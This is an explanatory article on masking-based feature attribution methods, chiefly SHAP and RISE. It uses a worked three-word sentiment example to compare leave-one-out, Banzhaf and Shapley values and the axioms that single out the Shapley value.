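# SHAP and RISE: explaining model outputs by masking inputs

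## What masking an input measures

SHAP and RISE are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Both are forms of feature attribution, which means they score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. These parts, called features, can be blocks of pixels in a photograph, columns in a table of patient data, or words in a sentence. Both methods compute these scores by hiding some of the features, running the model again on the rest, and recording how the output changes. A mask specifies which features are kept and which are hidden in one of these runs.

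Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the user wants to know which features mattered and by how much. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give an example where the answer was useful in *RISE*, which introduced the method. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had output "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. The pixel scores for "cow" were highest over the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training images included too few black sheep.

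Masking an input tests whether the model's output depends on that input. If hiding an applicant's age changes a loan model's score, then the score depends on age. Masking cannot show whether older applicants repay more reliably.

Masking needs only a way to submit an input and read a score. Many other attribution methods need access to the inside of the model, either to compute gradients (the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes) or to read a network's intermediate activations or attention weights. Outsiders have no such access to many commercial language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that proprietary interfaces expose neither gradients nor attention weights. Because RISE doesn't use a model's internals, it also remains in use as a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation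 Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it alongside methods that use a network's own structure, on the reasoning that if those methods cannot beat RISE, the structure has added nothing to the explanation.

### Three choices

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 published methods, including SHAP and RISE. They found that three choices specify each method: how it hides features, which output it scores, and how it summarizes each feature's influence from many masked runs. The choices are independent, so any way of hiding features can be combined with any output and any summary.

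Hiding is less simple than it sounds, because most models need a complete input. An image classifier expects a number for every pixel, so something has to stand in for the hidden ones. That stand-in is the baseline. With x for the input, z for a mask of ones (keep) and zeros (hide), and b for the baseline, *The Query Channel* (2026) writes the masked input as

x ⊙ z + b ⊙ (1 − z),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The baseline may be zero, an average, a blurred copy of the image or random draws from a dataset, and researchers dispute which is right. Text allows another option, since one can simply delete a word. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, deletes words by default because the result still reads as natural text. A placeholder symbol would preserve the positions of the other words, but it is a symbol that some of the language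 models in that audit never met in pre-training.

The output is usually the model's probability for one class, so the explanation applies only to that class. When ResNet50 detected both a bird and a person in a photograph of two birds, Petsiuk and colleagues drew a separate map for each label. Other methods measure the model's error against the correct answer, which shows whether a feature made the prediction better or worse.

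Whether a cue looks minor or substantial can also depend on the scale used to measure the model's output. Delaunay considers a model with two redundant cues for the same answer, where removing one lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the same removal lowers the value from about 4.5 to 2.8, a drop of more than a third. This doesn't make log-odds the better choice in general, and Delaunay found no consistent gain from using them on natural text.

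Once an analyst has chosen how to hide features and which output to read, each set of kept features, called a coalition, has a definite score. The value function v gives the score v(S) for each coalition S. If the baseline consists of random draws, v(S) is an average over them. These terms come from cooperative game theory, where a coalition might be a group of employees and v(S) the profit they make by working together. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the change in score when i joins it, v(S with i) − v(S).

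The best-known methods differ in how they summarize the results of masking. LIME (2016), for example, fits a simple linear model to the outputs of many masked runs and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

| Method | Stand-in for hidden features | Output scored | Summary for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (2013) | Grey or zero | Prediction | Change when that feature alone is hidden |
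| LIME for images (2016) | Default values, such as grey | Prediction | Coefficient in a fitted linear model |
| SHAP (2017) | Draws from data | Prediction | Shapley value, an average of marginal contributions |
| RISE (2018) | Zero | Prediction | Average output over masks that keep the feature |

Covert and colleagues class occlusion, LIME for images and RISE as methods that mask the image in the same way and examine the same model output. On that view, the three methods can start from the same masked images and scores and still rank the pixels differently.

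### Eight scores for three words

An imaginary model scores the sentiment of the phrase "not very good", with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for criticism. Hiding a word means deleting it. The three words, labeled N, V and G, form eight coalitions, and their invented scores are as follows.

| Words kept | Coalition | Mask (N, V, G) | Score v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | empty | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
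| not | N | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| very | V | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| good | G | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| not very | NV | 1, 1, 0 | −1 |
| not good | NG | 1, 0, 1 | −2 |
| very good | VG | 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| not very good | NVG | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

The table fully records how this model responds to masking. "Very" has no effect alone, but it raises the score of "good" from 2 to 4 and of "not good" from −2 to −1. Adding "not" to "good" changes the score from 2 to −2. Fixed weights for each word can't reproduce these scores, because "very" and "good" score 0 and 2 separately but 4 together. An interaction is an effect of several features that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

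An attribution reduces the eight scores to three numbers. The amount to explain is the score of the full phrase minus the score with everything hidden, which is −1 − 0 = −1.

### Hiding one word at a time

The obvious summary is leave-one-out, which measures how far the score falls after hiding each feature alone. It needs one run for the full input and one for each feature, so four runs here.

- "not": v(NVG) − v(VG) = −1 − 4 = −5
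- "very": v(NVG) − v(NG) = −1 − (−2) = 1
- "good": v(NVG) − v(NV) = −1 − (−1) = 0

Covert and colleagues trace the logic to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, and to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which you remove one circumstance and see whether the outcome changes. The three numbers are correct as measurements. Deleting "good" from this phrase leaves the score unchanged because "not very" already scores −1.

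The word "good" still affects the output. Its marginal contribution is 2 when added to the empty coalition, −1 when added to "not", 4 when added to "very" and 0 when added to "not" and "very" together. Leave-one-out uses only the last of these values.

The scores also sum to −4, when the total is −1. This is mainly because of "not", which gets −5 for cancelling the 4 points of "very good" and taking off one more. Neither "very" nor "good" receives credit for those 4 points, so the attribution includes the cancellation but omits most of what was cancelled. Adding each word alone to the empty coalition does not help much. The scores are then −1 for "not", 0 for "very" and 2 for "good", and their sum of 1 has the wrong sign.

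Leave-one-out fails more starkly when inputs are redundant. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either value is covered, the result is still certain to be 1, so hiding one value at a time makes both look irrelevant. But if both are covered, and 0 and 1 are equally likely in each place, the chance of a result of 1 is only 3/4. The two values together account for the remaining 1/4, yet leave-one-out assigns neither of them any of it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, which considers every subset, gives each value 1/8.

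This also happens outside toy logic examples. Covert and colleagues warn that correlated features can receive scores near zero even when they are important as a group. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to teams of language-model agents. In one case with redundancy, a reference calculation gave 3 points to role A and 11 to role B, while leave-one-out gave them 0 and 8. The paper also describes an extreme case in which every agent has an identical clone, so removing any one agent changes nothing.

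Leave-one-out assigns too much credit when the score requires features to be present together. Suppose a score is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Hiding either one lowers the score by 1, so leave-one-out assigns 2 points of credit in total when there is only 1 to explain. Whether it assigns too much credit or too little depends on how the features interact, which the user usually does not know in advance.

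SHAP and RISE mask features in many combinations and average the results, instead of only removing one feature at a time from the full input. The score for "good" therefore reflects its effect with and without "not" and "very" present. RISE averages the model's output over random masks that keep the feature. SHAP averages the feature's marginal contributions, weighted so that the scores sum to the total change in output from masking every feature. Some information is still lost, because three word scores can't preserve the outputs for all eight combinations of those words, but a feature that matters only in some combinations need not score zero.

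### From a sliding patch to random masks

In image recognition, masking began with one patch at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They covered part of a picture with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square across the whole image in fixed steps and using the changes in probability to form a heat map of the regions that matter.

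In Zeiler and Fergus's picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, one of the network's upper layers responded most strongly to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong internal activity in response to a region therefore doesn't guarantee that the final output depends on that region, whereas masking tests the output directly.

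Sliding a square mask over an image is leave-one-out with patches as the features, so it can also understate the importance of redundant patches. If a photograph shows two dogs, the score for "dog" may stay high whichever dog the square covers.

Researchers working on other kinds of classifier had met this problem before Zeiler and Fergus used their grey square. Štrumbelj and Kononenko cite two general explanation methods from 2008 that ignored one feature value at a time. In a 2009 paper, they proposed examining all subsets of feature values instead. In 2010 they proved that their way of sharing out the interactions gives exactly the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

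The obstacle was the amount of computation. Three words have 8 coalitions, 20 features have more than a million, and an image cut into an 8 × 8 grid has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The 2009 method also trained a separate classifier for each subset. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko dropped the retraining and estimated the averages from a random sample. Most such methods still use sampling to keep the computation manageable. The industrial inspection study that uses RISE as a control samples 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid.

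Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, share one additive form, and used results from game theory to identify a unique solution within it. A year later, Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE, which uses random masks. They wanted pixel-level maps for any image classifier and objected to LIME's reliance on superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that may not line up with the regions the classifier uses. Their paper does not draw on game theory, although Covert and colleagues later noticed that the RISE average is close to the Banzhaf value, a standard quantity in that field.

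## How RISE scores features with random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, gives every pixel of an image its own score. For a pixel λ in an image I, Petsiuk and colleagues define the score as

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ],

where f is the model's output for one class, M is a random mask, and the expectation E is an average over the masks that keep λ.

### From an average to a sum of masks

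A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and running a separate set of masks for each would be hopeless. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the definition. An expectation is a sum over all possible masks m, with each mask weighted by its probability. Requiring M(λ) = 1 drops the masks that hide the pixel and divides the other probabilities by P[M(λ) = 1], so that they add up to 1 again. Multiplying by m(λ), which is 0 whenever the mask hides the pixel, drops the right masks:

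S(λ) = (1 / P[M(λ) = 1]) × Σ f(I ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P[M = m].

Each output f(I ⊙ m) is now the same for every pixel, and only m(λ) differs between pixels. The importance map is therefore a sum of the masks, each weighted by the model's output on the masked image. A mask that leaves the probability of "goldfish" at 0.9 adds a lot to every pixel it keeps, while one that leaves it at 0.01 adds almost nothing.

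There are still far too many masks to go through, so RISE draws N of them at random and estimates the sum:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M(λ)])) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ).

RISE runs the model once per mask, however many pixels the map has, because it reuses each run to score every pixel. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) reuses samples in the same way to score training examples. To score n examples, its estimator needs n times fewer samples than one that samples coalitions separately for each example.

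### How RISE makes a mask

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not masking pixels independently. Slight changes to scattered pixels can greatly change a classifier's output, as adversarial noise does. Independent masking would also allow 2^50,176 possible masks for a 224×224 image, and a larger space of masks takes more samples to cover. Their procedure for generating masks has three steps.

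1. Draw a coarse grid, and set each cell to 1 with probability p and otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to a little more than the size of the image with bilinear interpolation, which makes the values change gradually from one cell to the next.
3. Cut out a window the size of the image, at a random offset of up to one cell in each direction.

The 2018 experiments used a 7 × 7 grid and a keep probability p of one half. For a 224 × 224 image, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and the enlarged mask measures 256 × 256 before cropping. The experiments used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older image classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet50.

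Enlarging the masks avoids sharp edges in the masked image, which a classifier might mistake for an object's outline, and makes the final map smooth. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) gives the intuition that importance varies by degree and that the neighbours of an important pixel are often important too.

After smoothing, many mask values lie between 0 and 1, so RISE dims some pixels instead of hiding them completely. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that applying the mask after preprocessing makes the baseline, the value that replaces hidden pixels, zero on the preprocessed scale. If preprocessing subtracts an average colour, hidden pixels take on that colour instead of black.

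### Ranks, not shares

The phrase "not very good" has only three words, so we can score all eight coalitions instead of sampling them. If each word is masked independently with p = 1/2, the coalitions are equally likely, and a word's RISE score is the average score of the four coalitions that contain it.

- "not": (−1 − 1 − 2 − 1) / 4 = −1.25
- "very": (0 − 1 + 4 − 1) / 4 = 0.5
- "good": (2 − 2 + 4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75

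RISE ranks "good" as the most positive word, whereas leave-one-out gave it a score of 0. But RISE's scores for the three words add up to 0, so they do not divide among the words the difference between the full phrase's score of −1 and the empty phrase's score of 0.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that a word is irrelevant. If the phrase had a fourth word that never changed the output, the average over coalitions containing that word would equal the average over all coalitions, which is 0.125. The score of 0.5 for "very" is therefore 0.375 above neutral.

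Image classifiers output probabilities, which are never negative, so RISE gives every pixel a score of zero or more, even pixels that lower the probability of the class. A reader needs the mean output over all masks to distinguish those pixels from ones that have no effect, and heat maps don't normally show it.

### The link to the Banzhaf value

The same neutral point explains how RISE relates to game theory. Let a be the average output over masks that keep feature i, and b the average over masks that hide it. The mean output over all masks is pa + (1 − p)b, and subtracting this from a leaves (1 − p)(a − b). If the masks treat each feature independently, the other features are equally likely to be present whether i is there or not. The difference a − b is then the average marginal contribution of i, and

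RISE score = mean output + (1 − p) × average marginal contribution.

When p is one half, every coalition of the other features has equal weight, and the average marginal contribution is the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value generalizes an index of voting power that John Banzhaf published in 1964. The Banzhaf values of "not", "very" and "good" are −2.75, 0.75 and 1.25. Halving them and adding 0.125 gives the RISE scores.

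Covert and colleagues describe RISE as averaging the model's output over the coalitions that include a feature and disregarding the rest, whereas the Banzhaf value also subtracts the average over the rest. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) lists the same weights for both methods when a coalition includes the feature, but zero weights for RISE when it doesn't. When calculated exactly, the two methods rank features the same way, because the mean output over all coalitions is the same for every feature.

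The Banzhaf values of the three words sum to −0.75, so they don't divide up the total of −1 either. But if an analyst treats "very good" as a single feature, its Banzhaf value is 2, the sum of the two words' separate values (0.75 + 1.25). Covert and colleagues think the choice between this consistency property and an exact division of the total may depend on the use.

Lin and colleagues also derive limits on how far attributions can move when the input or the model changes slightly, and the factor for RISE is half that for the Banzhaf value. If no masked output moves by more than some amount, a RISE score can't either, because it is an average of those outputs. The Banzhaf value is a difference of two averages, so it can move by twice that amount. RISE's advantage is smaller than it looks, since at p = 1/2 the gaps between its scores are also half as wide.

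Other keep probabilities p give a weighted Banzhaf value, which gives large coalitions more weight as p rises. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) and *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both use the fact that averaging this value over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. The average marginal contributions of the three words change as follows.

| Keep probability | "not" | "very" | "good" |
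|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −2.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | −4.51 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| close to 1 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

The top row shows the effect of adding each word alone to an empty phrase, and the bottom row shows the leave-one-out effect. When the keep probability p is above two thirds, "very" scores higher than "good". The choice of p therefore affects what RISE measures as well as its efficiency.

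For a linear model, a feature's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition, so p doesn't affect the ranking. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows that when a network's last layer is linear, applying RISE to that layer gives the same result as multiplying each of its inputs by the corresponding gradient, apart from a constant factor and an added constant.

For real image masks the link to the Banzhaf value is only approximate. A half-dimmed pixel is neither in the coalition nor out of it, and Covert and colleagues set such masks aside to get their exact result. The interpolation also ties neighbouring pixels together, so they are not masked independently. What holds for any masks is that the estimate tends towards

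mean output + Cov(f, M(λ)) / E[M(λ)],

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the output and the visibility of the pixel rise and fall together. A patch of water beside a goldfish is usually visible when part of the fish is, so it has a positive covariance with "goldfish" even if the classifier makes no use of water.

### Noise and misplaced credit

Petsiuk and colleagues show several cases where RISE fails. In some images, it finds the important features but also leaves high scores in the background. They attribute this partly to sampling only a subset of masks. They also report noisy maps when an image contains objects of different sizes.

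The added constant makes the noise worse. If a classifier outputs 0.6 for every image, every pixel should score 0.6, but each pixel's estimate depends on how many of the random masks kept it. With 4,000 binary masks and p at one half, this variation alone produces a typical error of about 1.6%. If the plotting software stretches its colours from the lowest score to the highest, the map will show bright regions even though the model ignores its input. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) explains more generally that estimators that reuse every sample can have high variance, because the scores they average are usually much larger than the differences between them.

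One fix is to subtract the averages first. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) adapts RISE to Aurora, a weather forecasting model, to explain outputs such as the humidity over Zurich. It replaces the original normalization with a regression estimate, which divides the covariance between the output and a cell's mask value by the variance of the mask value. For the classifier that always outputs 0.6, this gives exactly zero everywhere. With independent binary masks, the estimate tends towards the weighted Banzhaf value itself, so irrelevant features score zero and harmful ones score below zero.

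The regression estimate still has sampling noise. Koprolin and colleagues compared maps from two independent sets of masks on an 18 × 36 grid, and the average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. They measured this only for the regression estimate, so the results don't show how much it improved on the original. A fine grid needs many masks. On this grid, 1,024 masks are fewer than two per cell, while the 2018 settings for VGG16 amount to more than 80 per cell.

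RISE is very repeatable at those coarser settings. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, reran it three times on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Maps from different runs had an average structural similarity of 0.9996 for ResNet50 and 0.9994 for VGG16, where 1 means identical. This suggests that more masks would barely change most of these maps, and that some of the background haze has other causes.

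Sakowicz describes two problems. The first, "feature slicing", happens when a boundary between cells cuts through an object. In a picture of several goldfish, he redrew the cells so that a boundary crossed the highest-scoring fish, and the top score moved to another fish. RISE's random shifts reduce this problem by moving the boundaries from mask to mask, but a large object may still rarely appear whole.

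The second is "saliency misattribution", in which irrelevant regions get credit because they were visible together with relevant ones. Sakowicz expects this to shrink as the number of masks grows. More masks do reduce the effect of chance coincidences, but by the formula above, an irrelevant region will always keep the mean output as its score. When he raised the keep probability p on a picture of a dog and a cat, the gap between the dog's region and an empty one narrowed, as the formula predicts, because the marginal contribution is multiplied by 1 − p. The cat's region stayed low because the classifier's probabilities must sum to 1, so a visible cat lowers the probability of "dog".

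High keep probabilities can also change which parts of an object stand out. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the map then had lower scores over the eyes and snout than around them. The eyes and snout also raised the probabilities of "Shih-Tzu" and "pug". Sakowicz recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the image, but he based this on a search over settings with only two images and warns that its trends may not be reliable.

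Grid size involves a similar trade-off. Sakowicz found that maps from grids coarser than about 6 × 6 settle quickly but are blurry, while maps from grids finer than 12 × 12 are noisy unless there are more than 10,000 masks. Very coarse grids with a low keep probability also waste model runs. With 16 cells and a keep probability of 12.5%, about one mask in nine hides the entire image. His own variant excludes such masks and replaces the squares with irregular polygons. It did slightly better than RISE on tests that remove or restore pixels, and slightly worse at placing the highest score on the labelled object.

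### Captions and object detectors

RISE needs a single number from each run, so a more complicated output has to be reduced to one. For image captions, Petsiuk and colleagues use the probability of one word given the image and the words before it. They mask only the image, not the earlier words. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they make separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The word doesn't have to come from the model's own caption, and they also map "white" for the same picture. This is a small demonstration, and they don't measure how accurate the maps are.

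Object detectors are harder, because they return a list of boxes with labels. Masking the image changes the list, and there may be no box in the new list that corresponds exactly to the one in question. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE to deal with this. It compares the target box with every candidate box in the masked image and multiplies three numbers:

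- the overlap of the two boxes, meaning the area they share divided by the area they cover together
- the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, which is close to 1 when the detector sees the same kind of object in both
- the candidate's objectness, the detector's probability that the box contains any object at all (D-RISE leaves this out for detectors that don't report it).

The highest product among the candidates becomes the mask's weight, and the remaining steps are the same as in RISE. Because the scores are multiplied, a box in the right place with the wrong label gets a low score, and so does a correct label in the wrong place. The usual settings were 5,000 masks on a 16 × 16 grid. On the hardware of the time, an image took about 70 seconds with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, but the same set of runs could be used for all the objects in the image.

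The maps often extended beyond the boxes. Ski poles helped the detector find skis, and the area above a sink helped it find the sink because the tap was usually there. D-RISE can also explain a box that the detector never produced. In one photograph the detector missed a backpack, but the map for the correct box still highlighted the straps. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues conclude that the detector had picked up relevant evidence but lost the object at a later stage.

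Their best evidence comes from a case where they knew what the map should show. They trained a detector on images with a dot at the top-left corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. They also showed 32 crowd workers pairs of maps from a stronger and a weaker detector, for objects that both had found. The workers preferred the stronger detector's map 50.2% of the time and the weaker one's 27.4%. This shows which maps people trust but doesn't test whether either map was correct.

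### Choosing masks less randomly

Most recent variants of RISE change which masks it draws. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reviews methods for explaining models that read tissue images. It argues that random blocks may not match real tissue regions and that block size limits the map's detail. One alternative it describes, Transformer Input Sampling, is for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process each as a token. This method samples subsets of the tokens, so unlike RISE, it needs some access to the model's internals.

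Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace averaging with search in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. They consider methods based on random masks only moderately faithful. A greedy search adds whichever region raises the model's score most, then repeats with the remaining regions. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of regions.

The TRACE method starts much like RISE, with random masks, but each mask keeps exactly k regions. TRACE then selects the highest-scoring masks, makes the regions they keep more likely to appear in the next round, and draws new masks. This produces one small set of regions that work well together, whereas RISE scores each pixel separately and may miss a good combination.

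Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on two language models that accept images, using questions about whether an object is in a picture. Applying a single mask repaired 94.44% of the cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.00% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They also report that TRACE did better than RISE on tests that restore the highest-ranked regions first. Some of that advantage comes from TRACE's design, because its search maximizes the model's score on the regions it keeps, which is nearly what these tests measure.

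## The axioms that single out the Shapley value

RISE can rank the words in "not very good", but unlike the Shapley value, its scores don't divide the phrase's score of −1 among them. Exact division alone is a weak reason to choose the Shapley value, since giving each word −1/3 also divides the total exactly. The stronger reason is that only the Shapley value meets a short list of axioms, or requirements that one might reasonably place on a fair division.

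Sarpong and Commey defend comparing attribution methods by the axioms they satisfy. A proof can settle whether a method satisfies an axiom, so the answer doesn't depend on the dataset. They also think that when two methods disagree about a prediction, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

### Four axioms

Write φᵢ(v) for the score that a rule gives to feature i when the value function is v. The usual list has four axioms.

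- Efficiency: the scores add up to the full score minus the score with everything hidden, so Σ φᵢ(v) = v(all) − v(empty).
- Symmetry: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). Interchangeable features get equal scores.
- Null player: if v(S with i) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w). If one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

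Shapley's own list had three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because his efficiency axiom also covered null players. It requires that if the model's score depends only on the features in some group T, their attributions add up to v(T). The axiom also applies to T plus a feature that does nothing, and the total is the same, so that feature's attribution must be zero.

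### An average over orders

Suppose that the words join the phrase one at a time, and that each gets its marginal contribution at the moment it joins. The scores then depend on the order. The Shapley value averages them over all n! orders of the n features:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(features before i, with i) − v(features before i)],

where the sum runs over the orders. Three words have six.

| Order of joining | "not" | "very" | "good" |
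|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| very, good, not | −5 | 0 | 4 |
| good, not, very | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| good, very, not | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | −17/6 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

Every row sums to −1, because the steps lead from the empty phrase to the full one. The averages therefore sum to −1 too.

Some of these entries repeat. "Good" joins an empty phrase in two of the six orders, and it makes no difference to its contribution which word comes next. Collecting the repeats gives a weighted sum over the coalitions S that don't contain i:

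φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The first factorial counts the ways to arrange the features before i, and the second counts the ways to arrange those after it. With three words, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single word and 1/3 for the pair. For "good" this gives 2/3 − 1/6 + 4/6 + 0 = 7/6, as before.

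Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, write the same weight as 1 divided by n times the number of coalitions of that size. Each coalition size therefore gets the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition equal weight, so middling sizes get more total weight because there are many more coalitions of those sizes. With 20 features, coalitions of 6 to 13 other features get about 94% of the weight in the Banzhaf value, compared with 40% in the Shapley value.

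### Why no other rule will do

The average over orders satisfies all four axioms. The contributions in each order add up to the total, a null player contributes nothing in any order, and contributions under v + w are sums of those under v and w. If two features are interchangeable, swapping their positions in every order turns one feature's list of contributions into the other's.

To show that no other rule satisfies the axioms, we can split the eight scores into amounts, one for each group of words, that are added once all the words in the group are present. The amount for a single word is its score alone. "Not good" scores −2, while "not" and "good" separately add −1 + 2 = 1, so the amount for the pair must be −3. The same subtraction gives the amounts for the remaining groups, working from smaller to larger.

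| Group | N | V | G | NV | NG | VG | NVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

A coalition's score is the sum of the amounts assigned to all the groups inside it. Any value function can be written this way, if a non-zero score for the empty coalition is added as a constant. The constant doesn't affect any player's marginal contribution.

We can treat each payment, such as the 2 points for completing "very good", as a game of its own. "Not" is a null player in this game, so it gets 0. "Very" and "good" are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and efficiency requires those scores to add up to 2, so each gets 1. The same reasoning divides every group's payment equally among its members, and additivity then requires each word's score to be the sum of its shares.

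- "not": −1 − 3/2 − 1/3 = −17/6
- "very": 2/2 − 1/3 = 2/3
- "good": 2 − 3/2 + 2/2 − 1/3 = 7/6

The axioms left no choice at any step, so every rule that satisfies them must give these scores.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need not apply to games unrelated to the model. It is enough to impose them on the subgames of v, in which some features stay hidden throughout, and on any game made by adding and subtracting those subgames. The 2-point game is one of these, because it equals the game with "not" always hidden, minus the game with only "very" available, minus the game with only "good" available. An analyst who accepts the axioms just for one model's responses to one phrase is therefore still committed to the Shapley value.

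### Which axiom each rule breaks

The group payments also explain why other methods get the total wrong. Leave-one-out gives every member of a group the whole payment, because removing any one of them cancels it. It counts the −3 for "not good" twice and the −1 for the full phrase three times, which is why its scores add up to −4.

The Banzhaf value gives each member of a group of t features 1/2^(t−1) of the group's joint effect, which is the fraction of coalitions in which the other members are all present. In a pair, each feature gets half, so the whole effect is assigned. In a group of three, each gets a quarter, leaving a quarter unassigned, which is why the Banzhaf values of the three words sum to −0.75 instead of −1. In a group of ten, the shares add up to only about 2% of the effect.

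Both rules satisfy the other three axioms. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the family of rules that results from dropping only efficiency. These rules, called semivalues, use weights that depend only on the size of the coalition.

Each of the four axioms is necessary, because for each one there is a rule that violates it but satisfies the other three. For additivity, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule that assigns zero to null players and splits the total equally among the other features.

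| Rule | "not" | "very" | "good" | Axioms broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −2.83 | 0.67 | 1.17 | none |
| Leave-one-out | −5 | 1 | 0 | efficiency |
| Banzhaf value | −2.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | efficiency |
| RISE, exact, p = 1/2 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | efficiency, null player |
| One fixed order (not, very, good) | −1 | 0 | 0 | symmetry |
| Equal shares for all features | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | null player |
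| Equal shares for all but null players | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | additivity |

RISE violates the null player axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. RISE instead gives such a feature the model's mean output over the random masks. Subtracting this mean fixes the problem, but the scores still don't sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and fully masked inputs, as the efficiency axiom requires.

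### Young's theorem

In 1985 the game theorist H. Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without assuming additivity or the null player axiom. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) states Young's result that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity compares two value functions, v and w, over the same features. If feature i contributes at least as much to every coalition under v as under w, then φᵢ(v) must be at least φᵢ(w).

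If a feature's marginal contributions are identical under v and w, the condition applies in both directions, so the feature's two scores must be equal. A feature's score can therefore depend only on its own marginal contributions. This implies the null player axiom. A null player's marginal contributions are all zero, as they would be in a game where every coalition scores zero. Efficiency and symmetry give every player a score of zero in that game, so a null player must score zero in any game.

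The rest of the proof works by induction on the number of groups with a non-zero payment. Suppose the theorem holds for games with fewer paying groups. If a feature lies outside one of the paying groups, deleting that group's payment doesn't change the feature's contributions, so its score is the same as in the simpler game, where it equals the Shapley value by assumption. Any remaining features belong to every paying group. Hiding any one of them cancels all the payments, so these features are interchangeable. Efficiency and symmetry then require the rest of the total to be split equally among them, as it is in the Shapley value.

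Strong monotonicity is easier to defend than additivity as a requirement for explanations. Suppose a bank retrains its loan model and income now raises the score by more than before, no matter which other features are known. It would be hard to justify reporting that income had become less important.

### Lundberg and Lee's version

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) adopted Young's three axioms unchanged, including symmetry. A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* listed a different set of three axioms for explanations that consist of one number per feature and a constant φ₀, which represents the output when every feature is hidden.

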